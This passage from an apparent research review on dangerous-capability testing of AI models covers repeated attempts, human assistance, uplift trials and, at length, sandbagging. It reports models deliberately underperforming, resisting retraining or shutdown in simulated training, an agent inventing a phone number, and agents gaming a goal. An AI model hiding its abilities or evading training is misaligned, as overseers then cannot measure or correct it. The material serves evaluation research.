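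Both methods need access to the model's internals. With either, if the altered model rarely takes some route to the event that the original model does take, the tester will usually miss that route and underestimate the probability. The correction also becomes unstable over long outputs, because small differences at each word multiply. An agent's attempt at a network intrusion can run to hundreds of thousands of words, but Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length. For long tasks, testers still have to rely on ordinary runs.

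Outsiders who can only send prompts need a different approach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations of them and repeats. If each stage keeps the most severe tenth, prompts that survive four stages correspond to about the most severe 1 in 10,000 of the original population. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method found extremely long outputs and estimated their probability, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

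Eshra and colleagues stress that the probabilities refer to a population of prompts they constructed mathematically, not to real users' prompts. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, as output length does. A hacking task that gives no credit until the final password lacks such a score, unless the tester can award credit for intermediate steps.

### When many attempts match a real threat

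A high pass@k indicates a real danger only if someone could use the model in the way the formula assumes. The user must be able to recognise a success, withstand the failures and avoid being stopped before an attempt succeeds.

Hacking tasks often meet the first condition. In biology, however, a novice may receive 100 laboratory procedures, only one of which works, and have no way to tell which without trying them. If each takes two weeks to try, finding the right one will take about two years on average. A tester with an answer key can identify it at once, so the test does not account for this time. Kazdan and colleagues note that when nobody can check the answers, repeated attempts are useful only when combined with a method such as taking the most common answer. On such tasks, the tester should score the answer that the user would pick.

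Repeated attempts also reward lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 99% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when k, the number of attempts, is very large, flawed reasoning can reach correct solutions by chance, and it recommends values between 2 and 32. That range is sensible for measuring reasoning, but for a safety test the right k is the number of attempts the reference user could make, even if it is in the thousands. An exploit the model found by luck works as well as one it understood, provided the attacker can see that it works.

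How much a failed attempt matters depends on the task and on how many targets the attacker has. An attacker who needs to enter one particular network is set back by every failure. One who would be satisfied with any of 10,000 networks can try each once and move on. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that this second strategy solves more tasks on average than working on each one until it succeeds, for any total budget and however difficulty varies. If the failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to 1/√k, someone who refuses to give up on any task needs four times the budget to solve twice as many, while someone who moves on after each failure needs only twice the budget, as long as new tasks are available. For an attacker with many targets, a 1% success rate in a single attempt may matter more than pass@100 on any one of them.

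Detection can lower the risk considerably. Let δ be the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to notice the attacker and shut them out for good. With a success rate of p on each attempt, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)δ).

If p is 1% and δ is 5%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. Without detection, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of success, and 1,000 would make success almost certain. The formula assumes that δ stays constant and that the attacker cannot start again under another identity. When an attacker searches a copy of a program on a private computer, δ is zero and pass@k applies without adjustment.

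The formulas for pass@k also assume that each attempt starts afresh. A person who reads the error message from one failure and adjusts the next prompt, or an agent that keeps notes, may need far fewer attempts than the formulas predict. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods from their forecasts. To approach the worst case, a tester therefore has to run many attempts in parallel and some in sequence, giving the model the results of earlier ones. The tester has to pay for all of these, and for longer attempts with larger budgets, from the same funds.

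## What does helping the model reveal?

More attempts reveal little about a model that gets stuck at the same obstacle every time. If an agent cannot get past the login page of a practice server, a hundred runs will all end there. The tester can log in for the agent to find out what it could do inside.

The effect of help depends on how many obstacles the model faces. Suppose two models each complete a five-stage task about 0.7% of the time. The first passes four of the stages 90% of the time and the last stage only 1% of the time. The second passes every stage about 37% of the time. If the tester completes the last stage for both, the first model's success rate rises to 66% and the second's to about 2%. This reveals that the first model is weak at only one stage and the second at all of them, a difference that doesn't appear in their unaided scores.

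If the reference user could supply the same help, it belongs in B, the set of procedures open to that user. The assisted score is then a lower bound on W, the worst-case capability. If the user could not supply it, the score is an early warning, because the user may later get that help from a new tool, a better model or a skilled accomplice.

### A ladder of assistance

The table lists five kinds of help, ordered roughly by how much of the work the helper does.

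| Help | Example in a hacking test | Who could give the same help |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing an incidental block | Passing an anti-robot check | Almost any user |
| Supplying a fact | Naming the software version on the server | A user who knows where to look it up |
| Giving a hint | Suggesting that the agent examine the file-upload page | A user with some hacking experience |
| Choosing among proposals | Picking the best of several commands the agent suggests | An experienced user who watches every step |
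| Performing a step | Writing the exploit code | A user who already has that skill |

Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the threat. An anti-robot check is incidental if a spammer is using the model, because the spammer can pass it in seconds. But if the concern is a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, nobody will be there to pass the check for it, so the check is part of the task.

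The order is only approximate. A single fact, such as the server's password, can be the whole answer. Choosing among proposals can also add far more than it seems to. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one bad step ruins it, and a quarter of the model's proposals at each step are good. The model alone would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If an expert sees 16 proposals at each step and picks a good one whenever there is one, the success rate is about 82%. The expert supplies most of the judgement the task requires without ever writing a command.

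### Publishing an app with occasional help

Kapoor and colleagues planned for human help in their app-publishing experiment. They wanted to test whether the agent could get an app through Apple's submission process, more than its coding. That process involves signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It controlled a virtual Mac and had its own email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. It could ask the team for help at any time, and the team checked on it once a day and counted the interventions.

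The setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team then did two dry runs, without contacting Apple, and fixed the bugs they exposed. In the final run, the agent wrote a simple app for breathing exercises and submitted it within 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. Most of the $1,000 total went on checking the app's status every five minutes during the wait. Partway through, the agent switched to a cheaper way of checking, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

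People intervened five times to help the agent. Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as the approval of a two-factor login, so a person had to handle those. Someone also had to log in to the developer account, restart the scaffold after a crash, and approve the app's publication to comply with Apple's policies. The remaining intervention came when the agent could not find login details that the team had already given it. Kapoor and colleagues count only this intervention as unnecessary.

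Even that intervention is hard to place on the ladder. A team member suggested reusing the earlier login details. The agent briefly searched its memory but did not try to log in. It then recovered by finding an access key still stored on the machine. The suggestion may have prompted this, or the agent might have found the key anyway. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, and the team noticed only later. A count of interventions leaves out errors like this, which a more attentive helper would have corrected.

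Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it. They think that hiding a test from frontier models is increasingly futile, and that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. Telling the agent also let them explain that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but handing over an anti-robot check would not. Without this explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for permitted help, and the team would have underestimated it. But Kapoor and colleagues also suggest the disclosure as one possible reason for the invented phone number.

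A spammer could easily supply all the help the agent received, so that help belongs in the spammer's B. The amount still matters, because at ten minutes of help per app, publishing 1,000 apps would take about 170 hours of someone's time. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

Expert guidance is harder to interpret. In a March 2026 experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone, submitting solutions that gamed the goal. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network it trained could perform multi-step computations that were not in its training data.

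A tester who had seen only the first round would have underestimated what these researchers could do with Claude Code. But the second round does not show how much of the success was due to the agent. Someone who knew less about machine learning might also have guided the agent badly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention makes it hard to separate an agent's performance from the help it received.

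### Turning help into a probability

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate how often a model would succeed alone at tasks so hard that ordinary runs almost never succeed. Both methods involve giving the model help.

The milestone method splits a task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The tester starts the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes, and multiplies the results:

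P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. Suppose an agent has to enter a network, find a database and copy it, and passes each stage in 10 of 100 attempts. The estimate for the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If that is the true rate, a tester who instead ran the whole task 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

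The milestone estimate is also more precise. In this example, its standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for 100 complete runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method reduces the variance whenever the milestones are necessary steps.

If the model still fails, the tester can use the second method, expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N proposals and the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Picking the proposal in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which gives the estimate

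P(task) ≈ the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps.

The estimate assumes a probability for each position in the list of proposals (1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on), and these probabilities sum to 1 across an unlimited list. Suppose a task takes four steps and the expert picks the first, third, first and second proposals. The estimate is then 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/288, or about 0.35%, which corresponds to 8.2 bits of help.

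### How accurate the estimates are

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete unaided, so they could compare the estimates with actual success rates. The tasks involved using a command line, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, an expert guided three runs per task and saw 16 proposals at each step. The table shows five of the tasks.

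| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper end of milestone interval | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a series of files | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
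| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the actual success rate was above the upper end of the milestone interval, so a tester who treated the upper end as a cautious limit would have underestimated the success rate on most tasks.

The milestone method underestimates success rates because it misses runs that succeed by another route. In the file task, 79 of the 100 complete runs gave the right final answer, but only 46 of those also gave the right answer at every milestone in the right order. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that followed the prescribed path, the milestone estimates agreed with the actual rates on nine of the ten tasks. But an attacker cares only about the final result. The underestimate is likely to be larger on realistic tasks, since the team deliberately chose tasks with a strict sequence. Someone debugging a large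 program, for instance, can often fix the faults in several orders.

The expert method performed much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the actual rates. A step halves the estimate even if every proposal is good and the expert picks the first. The doubling task had eight milestones, so picking the first proposal each time gives an estimate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, although the model completed the task 96% of the time. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can raise its bit count to that of a hard task, so no formula can reliably convert bits into a success rate. The importance-sampling weights described in the previous section would hardly lower the estimate at a step where nearly every proposal is good.

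Multiplying the stages' success rates can also mislead if success at each stage has a common cause. Suppose one run in ten starts with a sound plan that carries the agent through both stages of a task, and every other run fails both. The agent completes the task 10% of the time. If the tester measures each stage separately from a fresh start, each has a 10% success rate, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 1%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to show that capping the average success rate at each stage does not cap the risk for the whole task.

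They also reanalysed one of the original DeepMind results. In a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten unguided attempts at every stage. Phuong and colleagues had calculated from this that a single complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success. The odds for a user who keeps trying depend on how much progress the agent loses with each failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty failures support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that 185 attempts at individual stages have at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, they support the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

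For example, the record is consistent at that confidence level with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage. At that rate, an agent that starts again after each failure has at most a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, while one that keeps its progress has a 98% chance. A user can often preserve progress by saving a copy of the machine after each success, so a tester looking for the worst case should allow for this. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't avoid any of the stages, and that it would do no better from positions it reached itself than from those the testers prepared.

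### Giving people the model

In a human uplift trial, people do the task, and researchers compare those who have access to a model with those who do not. These trials are particularly useful for biological threats, where someone has to carry out the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups.

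The trial's core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Among participants with models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing them.

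One of the trial's authors explains in an account published by METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. When participants asked for help with DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

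Written tasks allow a direct comparison between people using a model and the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, but on many tests the models did better alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices often tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models.

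Those novices could have submitted a model's answers unchanged. On the molecular biology test, W for a novice who knew which model to trust would therefore be at least 49%, about twice what the trial measured. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, higher than the 21% the best model scored alone. A tester needs both scores and should use the higher one as the lower bound on W. In laboratory tasks, participants can't simply submit a model's answers, because they have to turn its advice into physical work.

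Helping the participants also complicates the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model completed a three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Staff helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so neither figure measures what participants could have done without an expert nearby.

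Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting future procedures into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. This resembles the milestone method. Splitting the procedure shows which skills the model improves, but a tester who multiplied the segment scores would have the same problems as Højmark and colleagues.

A trial could come closer to the worst case by recruiting people who are already good at using models, training them for longer, and giving them a scaffold designed for the task. That would suit a reference user with time to practise. It would also add to the cost of trials that are already slow and expensive. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR. METR's account proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the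 faster tests that developers run on each new model.

### Plotting success against help

A single score from an assisted test mixes the model's work with the helper's. A tester can separate them by measuring the success rate at several levels of help. In the invented example below, each level also includes the help in the rows above it.

| Most help allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
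| Clearing incidental blocks | 40% | 10% |
| Supplying facts | 55% | 15% |
| Giving hints | 75% | 25% |
| Choosing among proposals | 80% | 60% |
| Performing one step | 90% | 90% |

The two models have the same unaided score and the same score with the most help, but Model A is more dangerous in the hands of most users. For a novice who can only clear incidental blocks, the lower bound on W is 40% with Model A and 10% with Model B. For someone with enough experience to give useful hints, the bounds are 75% and 25%. The 90% in the last row applies only to a user who can already perform the missing step.

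If help never lowers the model's score, the assisted score is also an upper bound on what the model would score unaided with the same prompts, tools and budget. Bad advice can lower the score, and so can a person who overrules a correct answer, which may have happened in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The way to draw the curve with the fewest runs is to start each run without help and move up the ladder only when the agent is stuck. Suppose that in 20 runs, an agent succeeds twice alone, six more times after the tester clears a block, three more times after learning a fact and four more times after a hint. This gives the first four figures for Model A. A run that needed a hint counts as a failure at every lower level. The tester has to decide in advance how long to wait before helping, because after an early hint there is no way to tell whether the agent would have recovered by itself.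 Separate runs at each level avoid this problem but require more runs in total, and with 20 runs per level the standard error of each score can still be as high as 11 percentage points.

A failure despite extensive help is more informative than a failure without help. If an agent can't break into a server even after an expert has written the exploit code, the missing code was not its only obstacle. OpenAI's use of hints in the gpt-oss cyber ranges served a similar purpose. Testers can also offer a new model the same levels of help and see whether it needs less than its predecessor did. A model that succeeds after being told a fact, where its predecessor needed an expert's help at every step, is more dangerous even if both still score zero without help.

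## What if the model is holding back?

Testers who add better scaffolds, more attempts or human help are assuming that the model is trying to do the task. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, may keep failing whatever tools or budget the tester gives it. If a weak model that is trying succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. A sandbagging model that always submits a broken exploit fails all 200, so its record looks the same as that of a model with no ability.

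This limits how much a tester can conclude from a failure. In the earlier example, the test found an existing ability 95% of the time, so a failure lowered the probability that the model had the ability from 50% to about 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that a capable model would hide the ability completely, a failure lowers the probability only to about 13%. Even a perfect search through prompts and scaffolds would leave it at about 9%. To lower it further, the tester needs evidence that the model is not sandbagging, or a method that works even if it is.

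*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes underperformance that developers build into a model for study from underperformance that arises from a model's own learned objectives. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add more mundane causes. A developer might train a model to fail safety tests, or might cause underperformance by accident, for example with training that stops a model from refusing openly but leaves it giving poor answers.

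### Do current models hold back?

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested frontier models for strategic underperformance by asking them about hazardous biology and virology in a simulated training run that gave them a motive to avoid shutdown or retraining. When the system prompt gave few details about the situation, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. With the fullest prompt, which also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

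The large drops show that these models can underperform when a prompt explains how, which is different from choosing to. The deliberately wrong answers under the sparser prompt may be a more immediate problem for testers, because they lower scores even though the model isn't scheming. A helpful-only model should give fewer of these answers. Redwood Research argues that if helpful-only training includes some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to harm would show up during that training and so would probably disappear.

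In a more realistic experiment, 12 models found the information about their training in files instead of a prompt. A language model judge classified 23.3% of runs as attempts to avoid training updates when the files contained the most information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. With 240 runs in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not spontaneously try to avoid training updates, since many reasoned about their training without acting on it. But 17.9% is not negligible, even though the files still contained information about the training. The experiment also covers models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

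A tester who does not know a model's true ability can compare its scores under two conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that it has already answered ten correctly and that a higher score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging. But the test's system prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so the result measures whether the model follows that instruction. The comparison would also miss a model that underperforms equally in both conditions.

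On multiple-choice questions, a score well below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them, since someone who did not know them would score at about chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces 12 or fewer correct answers only about once in 1,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this method from psychologists, who use it to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. However, a score near chance does not rule out sandbagging, because small models told to underperform did not avoid the right answers in this way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose options E and F 58% of the time, apparently without regard to which answer was right.

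### The argument for relying on training

Redwood Research's 2025 essay sets out when a developer could trust a capability test despite the possibility of sandbagging. The simplest case is that sandbagging is unlikely. If the developer cannot show that, it can fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks before testing it, but then has to defend three further premises:

- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on some of the training tasks.
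- The training signal penalises holding back, through a lower reward or a higher error.
- The penalty removes the behaviour, on the test tasks as well as the training tasks.

Redwood Research proposes three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely: the model cannot come up with the strategy, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as an honest model would. In 2025, Redwood judged that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Experiments by Jang and colleagues have since weakened the first kind of evidence, because several models reasoned explicitly about underperforming. Trends across models are often too irregular to help much. Better performance on easy problems is also weak evidence, because researchers have trained a strong model to reproduce a weaker model's pattern of successes and failures.

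### Models built to hide an ability

To test the premises about training, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). The models did a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The score with the password showed how much ability the researchers could hope to recover, and they then tried to recover it without the password.

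On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, recovering it took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

Prompting has had mixed results in recovering hidden abilities. Mahran summarises experiments from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which Hofstätter and colleagues hid models' abilities with passwords and with "circuit-breaking", which disrupts a model's internal representations of the hidden subject. Prompts recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

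Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made the problem harder by having one team hide abilities and another look for them. The first team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task unless its prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks, and only when the prompt described the available tools in the usual format. The other three models did not hide abilities, but two of them behaved in odd ways that might look suspicious, such as switching languages.

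The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In a further 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. The table combines results from the game with later experiments.

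| Method | Cedar, underperforms on many tasks | Oak, underperforms only on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8-point gain on hacking tasks |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain |
| Training on one correct example of the test task | Exceeded its score with the password | About 35-point gain on hacking tasks |
| Training on one correct example of a different task | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain on hacking tasks |

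The correct examples came from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, and the investigators trained on each one many times. They kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, so part of the improvement may be luck. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by training against refusals, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test tasks.

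Training was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An honest model gained 10 points on GPQA after training on one correct answer. Oak gained about 35 points on hacking tasks, but its password added only 13, so most of the gain did not come from ability the first team had hidden. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. The cause of a low score matters less if the aim is to find out what the model can do, provided the example did not give away the answer.

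### When the training misses the tasks that matter

Training does not always cover the tasks on which a model holds back. For example, training Oak on one correct answer from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score.

Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. The model may sandbag on only one of the ten, say the task of colluding with another AI system. In general, if a model holds back on r of N tasks and the developer trains on m chosen at random, the chance that the training includes none of the r tasks is

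C(N − r, m) / C(N, m).

With ten tasks and five used for training, this is 50% if the model holds back on one task, 22% if it holds back on two and 8% if it holds back on three. The developer could train on all ten, but would then find it hard to tell a recovered ability from a newly taught one.

Greenblatt and colleagues had more encouraging results. Training a model on some of a task's problems also unlocked its ability on the rest, and could unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. Similarly, training Cedar on one GPQA answer brought back other hidden abilities, raising its scores by 17 points on hacking tasks and 41 on tic-tac-toe. Redwood Research had predicted a trade-off of this kind for the model. If it holds back on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour, but if it holds back on only a few, those scores may stand out. Oak's hacking scores attracted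 some suspicion, but the investigators could not tell its mistakes from those of an honest weak model.

Apparent success on untrained tasks can also be an artefact of how researchers hid the ability. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes a model whose system prompt told it to underperform on Olympiad mathematics. Training on other tasks restored its score, but mainly because it made the model worse at following its system prompt. The same training might not raise the score of a model whose sandbagging comes from its weights.

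During fine-tuning on demonstrations, a model predicts each word of somebody else's answer. Redwood Research points out that a model might recognise that the text is not its own, imitate it well, and still hold back when it writes its own answers in the test. A tester can make this harder by mixing human-written passages into the model's own answers at irregular intervals, so the model cannot predict whose words come next.

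### When demonstrations and grades are too weak

The premise that training penalises sandbagging depends on the quality of the demonstrations or grades. A model that perfectly imitates a mediocre answer receives no penalty, even if it could do better. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models came to outperform Llama-7B but often still scored far below what they achieved with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap.

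Fine-tuning a model on good answers may not recover its full ability. In one task from the 2024 study, the model had to explain the fault in a piece of code. The researchers had trained the locked model's full ability with a method that went beyond copying reference explanations, and fine-tuning on those explanations recovered only part of it. Redwood Research expects the same problem with human demonstrations, because AI agents work differently from people. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work like a human expert may do worse than it would with its own methods.

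A demonstrator can sometimes be less capable than the model being tested. Jang and colleagues recovered the hidden programming ability of Qwen3-14B using only high-scoring answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. On programming tasks, a tester can select such answers by running the code. For open-ended research, the tester may have no correct answers to show the model and no reliable way to grade the model's own answers.

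People can partly compensate by working slowly. In Redwood Research's example, a person spends a week evaluating or constructing an action that takes an AI agent five minutes. This stops working once the model is too far ahead for a careful person to recognise its best work. The reward may then teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes, and the final score measures what the grader likes instead of what the model can do.

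### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

If testers can grade answers but cannot write good ones, they can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even simple versions recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the model's initial attempts were good enough. The initial attempts matter because this training can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces.

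One common method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. If attempt i receives reward r_i, its learning signal is

A_i = (r_i − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If every attempt fails, every reward is the same and the model has nothing to learn from. Suppose a sandbagging model gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training uses groups of eight attempts. Only about one group in 1,250 will contain a good answer, so the training curve stays flat, as it would for a model that lacks the ability.

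Jang and colleagues built models to test whether this can happen. When they used only a prompt to make Qwen3-14B underperform at writing efficient code for graphics processors, reinforcement learning restored its normal score within 100 steps. When they trained the model to underperform, the score stayed low for more than 500 steps. On biology questions, one version's score rose from 25%, the level of chance, to over 50%, while another's did not improve.

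They then trained versions that underperformed only when a cue suggested a safety evaluation. On a programming benchmark, the cue lowered the share of tests the model passed from about 65% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning restored the score when the model had been lightly trained to underperform, but not when it had been trained more heavily. On biology questions with a search tool, the model's accuracy with the evaluation cue fell during reinforcement learning, even though correct answers were rewarded.

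Fine-tuning on demonstrations restored performance in both cases. The heavily trained programming model recovered after about 100 steps of training on good answers. For biology, Jang and colleagues used 2,560 examples of good tool use, and ten steps raised accuracy in the evaluation condition from 80% to 98%. Reinforcement learning brought a model that wasn't holding back to the same level. On a separate virology test, recovery took up to 60 steps. Jang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on demonstrations as a sanity check, because a tester will not always have full demonstrations of a dangerous task.

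These experiments suggest two changes to reinforcement learning. The first is to give partial credit, so that training can favor an attempt that passes 8 of 20 tests over attempts that pass 3 or 5, even when none is fully correct. Jang and colleagues found that a model had more trouble resisting training on tasks with several tests than on multiple-choice questions. Redwood Research also suggests having people propose strategies, check that the model follows them competently, and, if its work is suspiciously poor, write better actions for it to learn from.

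The evidence that a penalty removes sandbagging is therefore good for fine-tuning on correct demonstrations and much weaker for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research suggests that demonstrations might work with so little data because sandbagging may rest on a simple line of reasoning, which a small change to the weights can remove. But if a model holds back on only one training task in 1,000, removing the behaviour barely improves its average score, so training may leave the behaviour in place.

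All this evidence comes from models that researchers designed to underperform. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might be harder to correct, as Taylor and colleagues warn. It might also be easier to catch if it had to reason openly about when to fail. These experiments also cannot reveal abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, because researchers need to know the model's full score for comparison.

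### What behaviour alone can establish

Mahran's partition theory, from October 2026, explains why testing an unmodified model more thoroughly may not help. An agent has to treat two inputs alike if it cannot tell them apart, so its perception divides all possible inputs into groups. Mahran calls this division the agent's partition.

Let P_A(s) be what an evaluator A perceives when given an input s, and P_B(s) what the tested model B perceives. If B can draw every distinction that A can, B has enough information to work out what A perceives. There is then a function h such that

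P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)) for every input s.

Suppose a weaker model's replies depend only on distinctions that A can draw. Its reply to s is then E(P_A(s)) for some rule E. Model B can follow the rule E(h(P_B(s))), which gives the same reply to every input, so no set of questions can separate the two models.

A model can hide an ability more easily than a weakness. If it cannot tell two inputs apart, it must give both the same reply, and at least one reply will be wrong if the inputs require different ones. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but they can establish a maximum only if the model performs as well as it can.

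Mahran illustrates this with a judge who reads only the final digit of a worked solution. A model that also sees whether the reasoning is valid can reply exactly like a model that sees only the digit. A third model, which mistakes 8 for 3, fails when the judge tests both digits. If the judge takes failure as a sign of sandbagging, he will accuse the honest model that misreads digits and clear the one that is hiding its ability to assess the reasoning. A second judge who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative model show that it has this ability. But a model hiding this ability can fail just as an honest model that sees only the digit would.

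Harder questions and richer scaffolds do not change this result, since they don't help the evaluator tell replies apart. Mahran predicts that more effort to elicit the tested model's capabilities will not make sandbagging easier to detect, unless it stops the sandbagging itself. A more discerning evaluator can help only if the imitation is imperfect. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning produces a different model. If that model succeeds, its success is new evidence of what the weights can be made to do.

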